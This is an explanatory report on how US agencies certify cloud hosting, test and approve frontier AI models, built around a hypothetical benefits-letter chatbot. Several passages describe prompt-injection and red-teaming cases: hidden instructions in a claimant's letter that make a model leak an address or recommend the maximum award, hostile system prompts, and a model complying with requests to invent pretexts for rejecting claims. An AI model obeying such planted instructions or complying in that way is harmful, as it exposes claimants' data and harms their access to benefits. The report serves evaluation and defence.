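# Safety audits and staged rollout of frontier AI models in government

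## What has to be approved before a government can use a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Government staff use these models for ordinary office work such as drafting, summarizing, searching files and writing code. Some of that work involves private records or leads to decisions about a person's income or liberty, so governments check a model before staff rely on it and often keep the first group of users small. A safety audit checks a model or its developer against stated criteria and documents the findings. A staged rollout expands use in steps, with a decision at each step to continue, hold or withdraw. Most of the public documentation on both comes from the United States.

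In practice, a government has to approve at least three things before it can use a frontier model: the hosting, the model itself and the use. The hosting, meaning the computers, networks and accounts through which staff reach the model, has to keep data safe. The model has to answer accurately, decline what it ought to decline and hold up against people who try to trick it. Approving the use means deciding whether a particular task should go to the model at all.

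Any of these can fail while the others pass. A chatbot on a secure government cloud may still invent payment dates. An accurate model doesn't protect privacy if a clerk uses it through a personal account and pastes in someone else's medical file. And an agency with secure hosting and a well-tested model could still be wrong to let the system cut off someone's disability payments without a person reading the case file.

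Checking the hosting and testing the model are not fully separate tasks. Suppose someone sends an agency a letter with hidden instructions, and the model obeys them and reveals another person's address. A flaw in the model's behaviour has then caused a data breach, and the people who checked the hosting and those who tested the model could each have assumed that the other group would check for this.

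Different people judge the hosting, the model and the use. An independent assessor, usually an outside firm, checks the cloud provider's security evidence. FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, draws on that check, and an agency official then accepts the remaining risk. An evaluator, who may work for the agency, a central government body, an outside laboratory or the developer, judges the model. An agency official, preferably one who answers for the results of the programme in question, decides on the use. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025), who directs the White House budget office, told agencies to make this last decision at the lowest appropriate level. Vought also treated accepting the risk of an AI use as a separate process from the security decision to authorize an information system,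 and neither can replace the other.

A security approval does not assess how a model behaves. FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), a draft plan for prioritising generative AI, limited the programme's review to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, and added that the review "does not certify the nature or quality of the functionality". When FedRAMP (2025) began moving AI chat services up its queue, its criteria covered access controls, separation of customer data, demand from agencies, availability through a government purchasing schedule and readiness for the security review. None concerned the chatbot's answers. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the programme now issues a "certification" instead of a "FedRAMP authorization", partly because far too many people took an authorization for a blanket acceptance of risk across the whole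 government.

### The vocabulary of checking

Due diligence is the broadest and loosest of the terms. It covers whatever an agency does to find out what it is getting before it commits, such as reading the supplier's documents, asking about past incidents, and checking who owns the company and what the contract allows. A common starting point is the model card, the provider's description of the model. IoT World Today's *Federal Framework Prioritizes Emerging Tech for Government Use* quotes FedRAMP's account of what a model card should cover, including the uses that suit the model, its training data, and any known limitations, biases or risks. Due diligence can end with a well-informed official and no written verdict, whereas an audit needs criteria set in advance and a finding that others can read.

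An evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. It might consist of 500 questions about pension rules with known answers, and the result would be the percentage the model answered correctly. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. It produces examples of failure more than rates. If a red team gets the model to disclose private data, the agency knows that the weakness exists, but two weeks without a finding shows only that those people found nothing with the access and time they had. An auditor may use both methods, along with the developer's records and interviews with its staff.

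The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services for the US government, runs USAi, a site where federal staff can try out models from several companies. FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025) describes three evaluations that models undergo before joining the site. The first covers safety, including whether the model produces hate speech, the second measures how well it answers questions, and the third is red-teaming. Passing them only admits a model to the site, and David Shive, then GSA's chief information officer, told FedScoop that every agency still had to decide for itself what risk was acceptable.

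The US standards institute NIST defines an *authorization to operate*, or ATO, in its glossary as a senior official's decision to authorize an information system to run and explicitly accept the risk to the agency, to individuals and to the nation, based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls. The official may know of faults and sign anyway. The ATO applies to the information system, which may contain a frontier model among many other parts.

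### How sensitive the information is

Hosting requirements depend on what information the model will handle, and US agencies sort information by the harm a leak could do. Public information, such as a published benefits handbook, needs no secrecy but still needs protection from tampering. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is sensitive and restricted but not classified, and it includes much personal, medical and tax data. The levels above CUI are classified. Disclosure of Secret information could cause serious damage to national security, and disclosure of Top Secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage. A lower classified level, Confidential, matters little for AI deployments. The Pentagon grades cloud services on a similar scale, called Impact Levels.

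The security level is based on the sensitivity of the information, not the quality of the model. The same model can run on a public website and, in a separate copy, on a Secret network. The copy on the Secret network needs isolated machines and cleared staff, but it will make the same arithmetic mistakes as the public one.

The level also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake could cause, so a use can be risky even when the data is harmless. For example, a public chatbot that explains who qualifies for housing aid may handle only public rules, but a wrong answer could still cause a family to lose its home.

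Vought's instructions do not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Those systems include classified ones, so at Secret and above other rules govern the use of a model as well as its hosting. An agency that trains a model further on its own files also risks the model revealing details of those files to people who were never allowed to read them. Vought asked agencies to assess this risk for each model and not to assume that it equals the risk of the underlying data.

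### A chatbot for benefit letters

Suppose a benefits agency, working under the rules for US civilian agencies, wants a chatbot to draft letters to claimants. After a caseworker decides a claim, the chatbot reads the decision and the relevant part of the file, then drafts a letter explaining the outcome, the amount and the deadline for an appeal. The caseworker checks the draft and sends it.

The work involves names, incomes and medical details, so it falls at the controlled unclassified information (CUI) level. The agency picks a cloud service that already holds a FedRAMP certification, so it doesn't have to examine the provider's security from scratch. FedRAMP's public preview of its rules for agencies (2026) still requires each agency to complete its own authorization before using a cloud service inside a federal system, and to base that decision on the existing certification package.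 The agency's authorizing official reads the package, staff set up the accounts and access rights, and the official signs an authorization to operate (ATO).

The agency still has to find out whether the chatbot writes good letters, so an evaluator gives it 500 closed cases and compares each draft with the decision on file. During the test, the chatbot must have the same access to documents as it will have when caseworkers use it, and the same system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user types anything). If ten drafts misstate something, the error rate is 2 per cent. If caseworkers catch nine in ten of these errors, an office that sends 10,000 letters a month will send about 20 with a mistake (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.1). The agency can compare that with the number of errors in letters its staff write unaided, though it may well have to collect that figure first.

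The use itself still has to be approved. The US rules are stricter for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Drafting a letter about a decision that a person has already made would normally fall outside that definition, provided the caseworker actually reads the draft. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, applies a similar test to AI-drafted job announcements. Kupor considers them generally not high-impact when the responsible official independently reviews, revises and adopts them. If the official adopts the draft without substantive, documented review, the use counts as high-impact. A benefits agency can apply the same reasoning but can't treat it as authoritative,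 because Kupor was writing about hiring and called these assessments the personnel office's own views, not official rulings of the budget office.

Small additions to the chatbot can change what has to be approved. Vought also presumes that translation is high-impact when it directly informs an agency decision, which would apply if the chatbot translated claimants' replies into English and caseworkers relied on the translation when they decide.

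### When the chatbot starts to recommend decisions

The letters go well, and a manager proposes that the chatbot, which already reads the files, also recommend whether to grant each claim. A caseworker would make the final decision. Because the model, cloud and staff would stay the same, the agency could easily mistake this for a new feature of something it has already approved.

The FedRAMP certification carries over because it applies to the cloud service, which has not changed. The ATO carries over only to the extent that the system still matches what the authorizing official approved. The chatbot needed the decision and a few pages of the file to write letters, but it may need the whole case database, and perhaps permission to edit it, to recommend decisions. The official then has to examine the new connections and consider the risk of a larger breach.

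Some of the earlier evidence still applies: if the model refused to write abuse before, it probably still does. But the 2 per cent figure measured how often the chatbot misreported a person's decision. It did not measure how often the chatbot would make a wrong decision itself, or whether its mistakes would fall mostly on claimants with irregular work or poor English. The caseworkers' success at catching errors in letters also does not show that they would catch wrong recommendations. A caseworker who has just decided a claim will notice a letter that contradicts the decision, but one who reads a recommendation first has no decision of their own to compare it with.

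Approval for one use does not carry over to another. Under Vought's definitions, significantly changing an AI system's intended purpose can count as a "significant modification", the kind of change that makes earlier evaluations and documentation misleading. Agencies must also presume that using AI to rule on requests for benefits is high-impact. An agency can rebut that presumption, but an official must give the reasons in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. Otherwise, stricter checks apply, including testing before deployment and an impact assessment. Someone outside the development team must review the assessment, and the official accepting the risk must sign it.

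Kupor's reading gives agencies considerable room to rebut the presumption that a use is high-impact. Even when AI recommends which applicants fail the minimum qualifications, Kupor considers the use typically not high-impact, provided that an official reviews the whole application and justifies the result from the record. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that a tool can then heavily influence an outcome without being subject to the safeguards. Anex-Ries welcomed the guidance in general and pointed out that a high-impact label does not forbid a use.

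On paper, Kupor and Anex-Ries are not far apart. Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal", meaning that a use is high-impact if officials in practice ratify what the AI produces, even if a human signs the decision. But the agency has to classify the use in advance, before it knows how caseworkers will behave when they are busy. Counting how often they agree with the chatbot would not settle the matter either, since 97 per cent agreement could mean that the chatbot is excellent or that the caseworkers are inattentive. Anex-Ries has the stronger argument on benefits, at least until an agency has evidence about how its own staff behave.

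A pilot could supply some evidence. Vought exempts a pilot from the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI if it is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency still applies the safeguards where practicable. The benefits agency might begin with closed cases, where a bad recommendation harms nobody, and slip in some recommendations it knows are wrong. It could then move to a few live claims and have caseworkers record their own decisions before seeing the chatbot's. That would show how often caseworkers abandon a correct decision because the chatbot disagreed.

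## What does a cloud security certification check, and what does it leave out?

FedRAMP exists so that agencies like the benefits office don't each have to examine a cloud provider from scratch. Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), describes the aim as a consistent, reusable process. How much an official can learn about a chatbot from a certification depends on what the provider had to show and how closely anyone checked it.

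### From the provider's evidence to the agency's signature

The provider starts by listing its service on FedRAMP's public marketplace, choosing a type of certification and assembling a package of evidence. FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) require every package to contain an overview, a real or example copy of the reports that the provider will send after certification, and a Security Decision Record. The record is the core of the package and contains the provider's explanation of how it meets each security requirement, with the assessor's findings beside it. In the seven days before it applies, the provider must check that the package describes the service as it currently stands. The provider is also responsible for every statement in the package, including any that a consultant wrote.

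An independent assessor then checks the evidence. Except at the entry level, the assessment can be no more than three months old when the provider applies. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether the safeguards the provider describes are in place, from validation, which checks whether they work. Assessors have to look at the safeguards themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, because documents and screenshots are not enough. They write a summary for each requirement and an overall summary that includes failures and disputes. The provider must include these summaries in the package without changing their meaning.

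Assessors used to end with an overall recommendation. Now, when a provider applies directly to FedRAMP, the programme's own staff make the official assessment and expect the assessor to explain the findings and any concerns. FedRAMP has also told assessors to stop enforcing "ghost rules", which are requirements that aren't written on its website.

Certification leaves the authorization to operate (ATO) to each agency, and FedRAMP describes its own enforcement authority as minimal. The agency rates its system by the harm a failure could do, reads the package and adds any protections it finds missing. It also documents which settings are its responsibility, since a well-secured service can still leak data if an agency gives the wrong people accounts. The agency's official then decides whether to sign the ATO.

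On an older path, an agency first sponsors the provider and completes its own ATO. It then sends the signed letter to FedRAMP, which checks that the package is complete and issues the certification. A provider on this path can't proceed until it finds an agency willing to sponsor it.

Australia does not certify cloud services. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, kept a list of services it had certified until 2020, but now only endorses individual assessors under the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). An IRAP assessor checks a system against the government's Information Security Manual and reports which controls work and what risks remain, but does not pass or fail it. An authorising officer at the agency that would use the system reads the report and decides whether to approve it. So when a supplier advertises a service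 as "IRAP assessed at Protected", an assessor has examined its controls for data at that classification, but a buyer has to read the report to find out how well they worked. FedRAMP has moved some way towards this model by dropping the assessor's recommendation, though it still issues a certification.

### Written controls and automated checks

The sponsored path belongs to Rev5, the older type of certification, named after the fifth revision of a NIST catalogue of security controls. A control is a single safeguard, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* counts 156 controls at the Low level, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High in the lists FedRAMP published in 2023. Providers traditionally wrote long accounts of how they met each control, and many built a separate government version of their product, known as a "gov cloud". At each annual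 assessment, assessors usually reviewed a rotating selection of the controls.

FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "a program operating in crisis" at the start of the 2025 fiscal year. Final authorizations were taking more than a year and sometimes almost two, and only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. The delay was especially awkward for AI, since a developer that waited two years would probably have replaced its best model several times.

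The newer type, 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, starts from the commercial product as it already runs. The provider reports on Key Security Indicators instead of describing hundreds of controls. Each indicator is a short statement of a result that good security should produce. The provider chooses how to reach each result and uses software to check repeatedly that it still holds. An agency can see how a safeguard performed over several months, whereas a traditional assessment mainly showed how it looked when the assessor visited. The two types are becoming more alike, because FedRAMP's new rules also push Rev5 providers towards machine-readable packages and technical checks.

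### Checking one indicator

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), for example, defines the Restricting Network Traffic indicator in one sentence: the provider must persistently review its machines to ensure they are "appropriately configured to limit inbound and outbound network traffic".

Suppose the chatbot that drafts benefit letters runs on a group of servers that only need to accept requests from the agency's gateway, return drafts to it and send records to a log store. The provider lists these connections and sets its firewall to allow no others. For the level of certification that most services hold, it then needs at least two automated methods of checking. One program might compare the live firewall settings with the approved list every hour. Another might try to connect from an address that is not on the list and record whether the firewall blocked the attempt. The second program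 can catch traffic getting in by a forgotten route even when the settings look right. The first can catch an unapproved address that an engineer has allowed but the second program didn't test.

The provider must also supply at least six months of results, or about 4,400 from each program at one check an hour. A new service without this history can still get its first certification if the checks are running and the provider agrees to build up the record. The assessor would read the code of both programs, look at how the approved settings reach the firewall, and confirm from the traffic figures that the firewall stops what it should.

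Checking for tight limits on outgoing traffic is worthwhile because they make it harder for an attacker who takes over one of the servers to steal claimants' files. But the chatbot's drafts leave through an approved connection, so the firewall lets a letter through even if it gives the wrong appeal deadline.

### The 2026 rules and the four classes

FedRAMP began calling its approvals certifications on 4 May 2026, according to its change log (FedRAMP, 2026). On the same day it replaced the Low, Moderate and High labels on cloud services with Classes A to D. The full rules behind these labels, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, followed in late June.

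Agencies still rate their own systems low, moderate or high, according to the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. The Pentagon's Impact Levels are a separate scale. A FedRAMP class describes how much evidence the provider has committed to supply, and how often. FedRAMP warns that the class does not measure how secure the service is, and adds that many companies with world-class security choose Class A or B to keep government prices in line with commercial ones. Even a law firm's guide, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), misses this warning and says that the classes represent "the level of security to be provided by the cloud service".

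For 20x, the main differences between the classes are these:

| Class | Closest old level | Automated checks for each indicator | History of results | Where FedRAMP presumes the evidence is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | Optional | Optional | Pilots, testing and uses with very low risk |
| B | Low | One, recommended | Recommended | Most low-impact systems |
| C | Moderate | At least two | At least 6 months | Most low- and moderate-impact systems |
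| D | High | At least four | At least 18 months | Most systems at any impact level, except classified ones |

For Class A, the provider needs a recent assessment under another scheme, most often SOC 2 Type II, a security audit that many commercial software companies already commission. Once the service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher (FedRAMP, 2026). The required evidence therefore increases in stages, from a light check for a pilot with a few users to stricter requirements if agencies come to depend on the service.

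FedRAMP is phasing out Rev5 over two years. Its *Propelling Change* (2026) makes the Consolidated Rules mandatory for everyone from 1 January 2027 and ends applications for new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026), a summary by another law firm, adds that the last grace periods end on 1 February 2028, after which services that don't comply lose their certification. It gives 31 December 2028 as the planned end of existing Rev5 authorizations, but FedRAMP's own preview of the rules in May 2026 said that holders could keep theirs until at least that date.

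Providers of the most critical services can still get Class D certification only through Rev5, with a sponsoring agency. In July 2026, FedRAMP hoped to offer Class D formally through 20x in early 2027, and in October it published draft requirements for a pilot. If the formal launch slipped by more than a few months, new providers at that level would have no way to get certified unless FedRAMP also moved the June deadline.

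### How AI services moved up the queue

On 12 August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together the technology heads of federal agencies, asked FedRAMP to prioritize AI chat services. FedRAMP's new criteria took effect six days later. A 2024 draft scheme would have prioritized at most three services of the same kind and returned the rest to the ordinary queue. The 2025 criteria had no such cap, but they were narrow in other ways.

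To qualify, a service had to be a conversational AI product for routine, repeated use by federal workers. FedRAMP wanted single sign-on and other tools for managing many accounts, and a guarantee that whatever a model learned from a customer's data would stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise. The service also had to be on GSA's purchasing schedule, and to have either demand from at least five major agencies or the council's recommendation. The provider had to be able to meet the 20x authorization requirements within two months of acceptance, but FedRAMP did not commit to making a decision in that time. GSA acknowledged that the push would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects.

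OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise joined the priority list on 2 September 2025, with a target of Low authorization by early November. FedRAMP's marketplace lists it as certified from 9 January 2026. The process took about four months, including a six-week government shutdown, but was still far quicker than the old route.

Authorizations at the Moderate level came through a second pilot, which ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026. In its recap, FedRAMP (2026) counted 14 qualifying submissions. A first group, limited to three participants, received pilot authorizations on 6 March, and six more providers had received theirs by 27 April. FedRAMP was enthusiastic about the new approach but reported that assessors "faced a lack of clarity regarding the necessary depth and coverage of testing", a problem that bears on everything the pilot approved.

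This matters more under 20x, where each provider designs its own checks, than it would under Rev5. One assessor might read every line of the code behind an indicator while another tries a few cases, and both services would receive the same label. FedRAMP accepted that assessors needed more guidance. The Consolidated Rules now require them to examine every indicator at a technical level, though phrases like "as appropriate" still leave much to their judgement. An agency that wants to know how thoroughly a service was examined has to read the assessor's summaries in the package.

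OpenAI (2026) announced its 20x Moderate authorization on 27 April, covering ChatGPT Enterprise and the platform programmers use to connect their software to OpenAI's models. The company wrote that the milestone "did not require choosing between speed and rigor". That is hard to accept on OpenAI's word alone, because the pilot's assessors were unsure how much rigour it required. The marketplace now labels the product a pilot certification at Class C. The label is informative because the pilot required less automation. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the pilot required automated validation for at least 70 per cent of the indicators, whereas full Class C requires two automated methods for every indicator.

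The government version of ChatGPT differs slightly from the public one. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, customers who connect their own software get all the flagship GPT models that the commercial version offers, but not its specialized image or speech models. The certification therefore applies to the service rather than to a particular model. The web version of the government chatbot searches stored copies of web pages instead of the live web, so a caseworker who asks for a current benefit rate could get last month's figure. OpenAI advises users to check the source separately when they need current information.

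The first full Class C certification under the new rules went to Perplexity, whose AI search engine answers questions and cites web pages. GSA gave Perplexity priority in November 2025, when only one other AI service had that status (GSA, 2025). An earlier FedRAMP marketplace entry, *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, shows it certified at Class B from 1 February 2026. The Class C status dates from 28 October, and the company's assessor, 360 Advanced (2026), announced it on 2 November. According to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026), the assessor said it had examined the indicators, the automated methods for checking them and the machine-readable evidence.

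Perplexity's platform uses language models from other companies, as FedScoop noted when GSA signed its deal with the firm. It can also search the live web inside the certified environment, which the government version of the ChatGPT web service does not do. Live search gives more current answers, but it also exposes the model to anything published on a web page, including hidden instructions. Two Class C products can therefore differ in ways that matter a great deal to the person reading the answer. Since 2 November the marketplace has at least listed the outside resources that each service depends on and marked which of them lack a certification.

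Few services had full 20x certifications in early November. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports seven at Class A and none at Class B. Another 12 services, including Google's Gemini for Government, had pilot certifications at Class B, and about 14 had them at Class C. Nearly 100 products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic.

### What falls outside the requirements

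Every Class A provider has to report on seven indicators, which cover staff training, the logging of changes, network traffic, account management, sign-in methods, incident procedures, and the protection of information from unwanted access or modification. A service could satisfy all seven even if its model often made up answers. Higher classes add more indicators, but the additional ones in FedRAMP's *Policy and Inventory* (2026) are similar, such as automatic inventories of equipment and evidence that executives support the provider's security goals.

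Each year, the assessor of a Class C service must cover "red team exercises" and "information input validation", which are among the Rev5 controls that sound closer to AI testing. In NIST's catalogue, a red team exercise simulates an adversary who tries to break into an organization's systems, and input validation means checking that incoming data has an acceptable form, such as a date in a date field. An assessor could try to slip the model hidden instructions through the chat window, but neither control specifically requires this.

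Other failures involve no breach. The chatbot might tell a claimant that she has 30 days to appeal when the law gives her 60. Every safeguard would have worked, since the right caseworker signed in, the connection was encrypted and the log recorded the request. The chatbot might also write vaguer explanations to people with foreign names. An assessor who examines accounts and firewalls won't see this bias, because it appears only when someone compares many letters.

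Unsafe compliance, where a model does something it should refuse, is just as hard to detect through a security assessment. An employee with a valid account might ask the chatbot for plausible pretexts to reject claims from people who are unlikely to appeal. Access controls determine whether the employee may use the chatbot, but not what it will write.

FedRAMP's definition of an incident has the same limits. As Davis Wright Tremaine quote it, a reportable incident is one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. An agency might argue that a false letter in a case file damages the integrity of its data, but in security work "integrity" normally refers to improper alteration or destruction, so a provider could reasonably answer that nobody had tampered with the data. Similarly, because of the ban on ghost rules, an assessor who happened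 to notice the wrong deadline could hold it against the service only by citing a written FedRAMP requirement that the service had broken.

There are decent reasons to leave all of this out. A wrong date does real harm in a benefits letter and almost none in a training exercise. A cloud provider can't know what each office will do with its product, so someone who knows the task is better placed to judge the answers. FedRAMP also hopes to certify thousands of services, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

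Officials may think the certification covers more than it does. FedRAMP's 2024 draft framework carried a disclaimer about quality, but the programme removed the framework's page in January 2025, and the current page on the priority for AI has no equivalent. When GSA announced the priority scheme, Josh Gruenbaum, who headed its purchasing arm, called FedRAMP reviews "a critical step in getting trusted AI tools deployed across government". An official could easily take "trusted" to mean that the tools' answers are reliable.

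## What does a safety audit of a model for government use involve?

Someone still has to test whether the model's answers are good. The best-documented attempt in the US government is GSA's testing of models for its USAi site. More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*).

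GSA tests each model once for all agencies, so its results can't cover what a particular office will ask the model to do. An audit of one use starts with a description of the job, before GSA's tests, and continues after them. Most of the rules for civilian agencies come from Vought's 2025 memorandum, M-25-21.

### Defining the use and the harms

The benefits office, for example, plans to let its chatbot recommend whether to grant claims. Before anyone runs a test, the auditor writes down what the chatbot will read and produce, who will act on its recommendations and how long they will have. The auditor then lists the possible errors and ranks them by severity. Wrongly refusing a claim may cause someone to lose their home. Wrongly granting one costs the agency money, some of which it can recover, and a clumsy sentence does almost no harm. The office should set a separate limit for each kind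 of error before it sees any results, because a team that has already spent six months on a project is likely to find almost any score acceptable.

How much checking the office must do depends on whether the use is high-impact. Under Vought's definition, the AI's output has to be a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of these:

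- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

Vought also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Besides benefits, federal employment and translation, they include diagnosing patients, assessing the risk posed by people who seek asylum, forecasting crime, controlling traffic systems and limiting the reach of protected speech. Vought writes that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But an AI tool can play a minor part in one of these activities without being high-impact if nobody bases the decision mainly on its output.

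For a high-impact use, the office must complete an impact assessment before it deploys the chatbot. The assessment covers the chatbot's purpose and its expected benefit compared with how the agency does the job now, so the office also needs its caseworkers' error rate. It also covers the data behind the system and whether it suits the purpose, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and savings, and the dates for repeating the assessment. Vought also asks agencies to consider the effects of not using AI. If claimants now wait five months for a decision, a slightly less accurate chatbot that cuts the wait to one month might leave them better off.

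### Getting access to the system

An agency that buys a commercial model can rarely inspect its code or training data. Vought accepts two substitutes. The agency can send questions to the service and study the answers, or it can give its test data to the vendor and receive the results. The first option is safer because a vendor that runs the test sees the questions, and the agency has to trust that the vendor did not run the test several times and report only the best score.

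GSA gets access to the models through the big cloud companies. Zach Whitman, then its chief AI officer, said in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models* that GSA had contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and ran the models they hosted within its own infrastructure. He added that not every agency has all three contracts. GSA could study Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, once Microsoft offered it on its cloud.

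The route matters because a cloud company may add its own filters to a model. If the benefits office tests the model through one cloud and caseworkers later use it through another, the test results may not apply. For the attacks described below, it also helps if the evaluator can read the system's logs to see which files the chatbot opened, as well as what it wrote.

### Choosing tests that fit the task

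Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. A high score on a general benchmark is some evidence that a model reads well and reasons competently, but little evidence that it can decide a benefits claim. An exam-style question contains everything the model needs to answer it, while a claim file may contain contradictory payslips and lack a crucial document. The right response may be to ask for that document, which would earn no marks on a benchmark that scores only final answers.

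Benchmarks also average serious errors together with minor ones. A model that gets 95 per cent of questions right might make all its mistakes on the rules for people with irregular income, who may be the claimants most likely to need a careful decision.

The test questions may also have been in the model's training data, since developers train models on enormous amounts of text, which can easily include a published benchmark. Vought encourages agencies to check for this problem, called overfitting, and to make sure that vendors do not train on the test data. One simple check is to change the names and amounts in known questions and see whether the score falls. Testers can also keep the questions private, as NIST does in its AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But the first phase covers quantum science,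 genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*), so it does not test the work of a benefits office, for example.

GovTech, the agency that builds digital services for Singapore's government, focuses on the finished application. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), its staff argue that testing the underlying model is not enough, because system prompts, document retrieval and filters also affect how safe an application is. They first list the risks relevant to the organization, then test the whole application against that list. They tried this on several applications inside GovTech. The same model can therefore pass in one application and fail in another, and a benchmark score for the model alone cannot show this difference.

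The benefits office's own closed cases are the natural test material. A random sample of 500 would give a realistic error rate. The evaluator might add 100 deliberately hard cases, such as files with missing pages or claims affected by recent changes in the law, and report those results separately so that they don't distort the main figure. The evaluator can't assume the office's old decisions are correct, because if the office wrongly refused certain claims for years, a chatbot that repeated the mistake would be scored as correct. Two experienced caseworkers should decide each test case again without seeing the old decision or each other's, and a third should settle any disagreement.

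### What GSA tests, and why it uses three system prompts

GSA uses its safety, performance and red-teaming evaluations to decide which models agencies can try on USAi. In FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*, an official described GSA as a "curator of sorts" that prefers American models. Whitman said GSA also wanted to see whether models performed as well as their makers had advertised to agencies.

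Whitman told FedScoop that GSA testers first run a model with no system prompt, to see how it behaves in a neutral state. They then add a normal system prompt, and finally a "negative" one that pushes the model towards bad behaviour.

Testing with no system prompt shows what the developer's training achieves on its own. Testing with the normal prompt comes closer to what staff will experience. The hostile prompt shows how far the model's good behaviour depends on its instructions, which anyone with the right access can change. A month earlier, for example, someone had apparently added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to "shy away" from certain claims, and some of its answers then praised Hitler.

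Suppose a tester sends two models the same 200 requests for abusive text:

| System prompt | Model A complies | Model B complies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 times | 6 times |
| Normal | Once | Once |
| Hostile | 90 times | 8 times |

The two models look equally safe in ordinary use, but a careless or malicious change to the system prompt would do far more damage with Model A. An agency that chose Model A anyway, perhaps because it was better at reading medical files, would need to restrict who could edit the prompt and record every change.

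The benefits office's prompt will differ from GSA's normal one, so the office has to repeat this part of the test with its own prompt. A long prompt full of benefit rules can change a model's behavior in unintended ways. For example, an instruction to always be helpful to caseworkers might make the chatbot more willing to invent a reason for refusing a claim.

### Attacking the system

Besides asking a finished chatbot for offensive text, a red-teamer might hide an instruction to recommend the maximum award in the white space of a claimant's medical letter. Another might pose as a caseworker and try to obtain a neighbour's file. The testers record every step so that engineers can repeat the attack after attempting a fix.

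Software can send thousands of variations of a known attack, which a human tester would find tedious. People are still useful for thinking of new attacks, especially if they know the government work involved. A former fraud investigator will have better ideas about forged payslips than a software engineer.

GSA has published some of its red-teaming work on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a project called ViolentUTF. FedScoop found that an accompanying guide covers harms such as toxicity and misinformation. GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether it used other red-teaming software or was evaluating whether GSAi, its in-house chatbot, could spread misinformation. It is therefore hard to know how closely the public code matches the test GSA actually runs on models.

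### Scoring the results

The 2 per cent error rate in the trial of benefit letters came from a single sample of 500 cases, and a different sample would have given a slightly different figure. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, runs from about 1.1 to 3.6 per cent. The earlier estimate that 20 faulty letters would reach claimants each month is therefore less precise than it looks, and the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 36.

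Small groups are a bigger problem. Suppose 40 of the 500 letters went to people with irregular work, and two of those were wrong. The error rate is 5 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 17 per cent, so the test can't show whether the chatbot treats these claimants worse than others. Even if all 40 letters were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7.5 per cent, because the upper limit is roughly 3/*n* when *n* random tests produce no failures. The office would need to test several hundred letters to people with irregular work to get a useful answer.

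To test separately for bias, the evaluator can copy each case file, change only the claimant's name, and count how often the recommendation changes. Running the identical file twice also helps show how many of those changes have nothing to do with the name, since a model may give different answers to the same question.

USAi gives agencies scores to start from, so administrators can compare models by cost, speed, usability and sensitivity to bias. GSA's David Shive told FedScoop that users could see which models had the highest and lowest bias scores. He also said that each agency gets its own copy of USAi and that GSA cannot see other agencies' usage data. This protects agencies' privacy, but if a model that passed GSA's tests does badly in an agency's benefits office, GSA will not find out unless someone there reports it.

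### Who decides, and on what conditions

GSA's testers do not approve a model themselves. Whitman described taking the results to a "safety board" and asking whether the model met its standards. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) describes two bodies that might fit. A board of senior executives, chaired by the deputy administrator, makes decisions about AI across the agency. Beneath it, the AI Safety Team assesses the risks of AI applications. The team includes staff from ten offices, among them lawyers and specialists in civil rights, purchasing and personnel. Whitman probably meant one of these bodies, or a meeting of some of their members.

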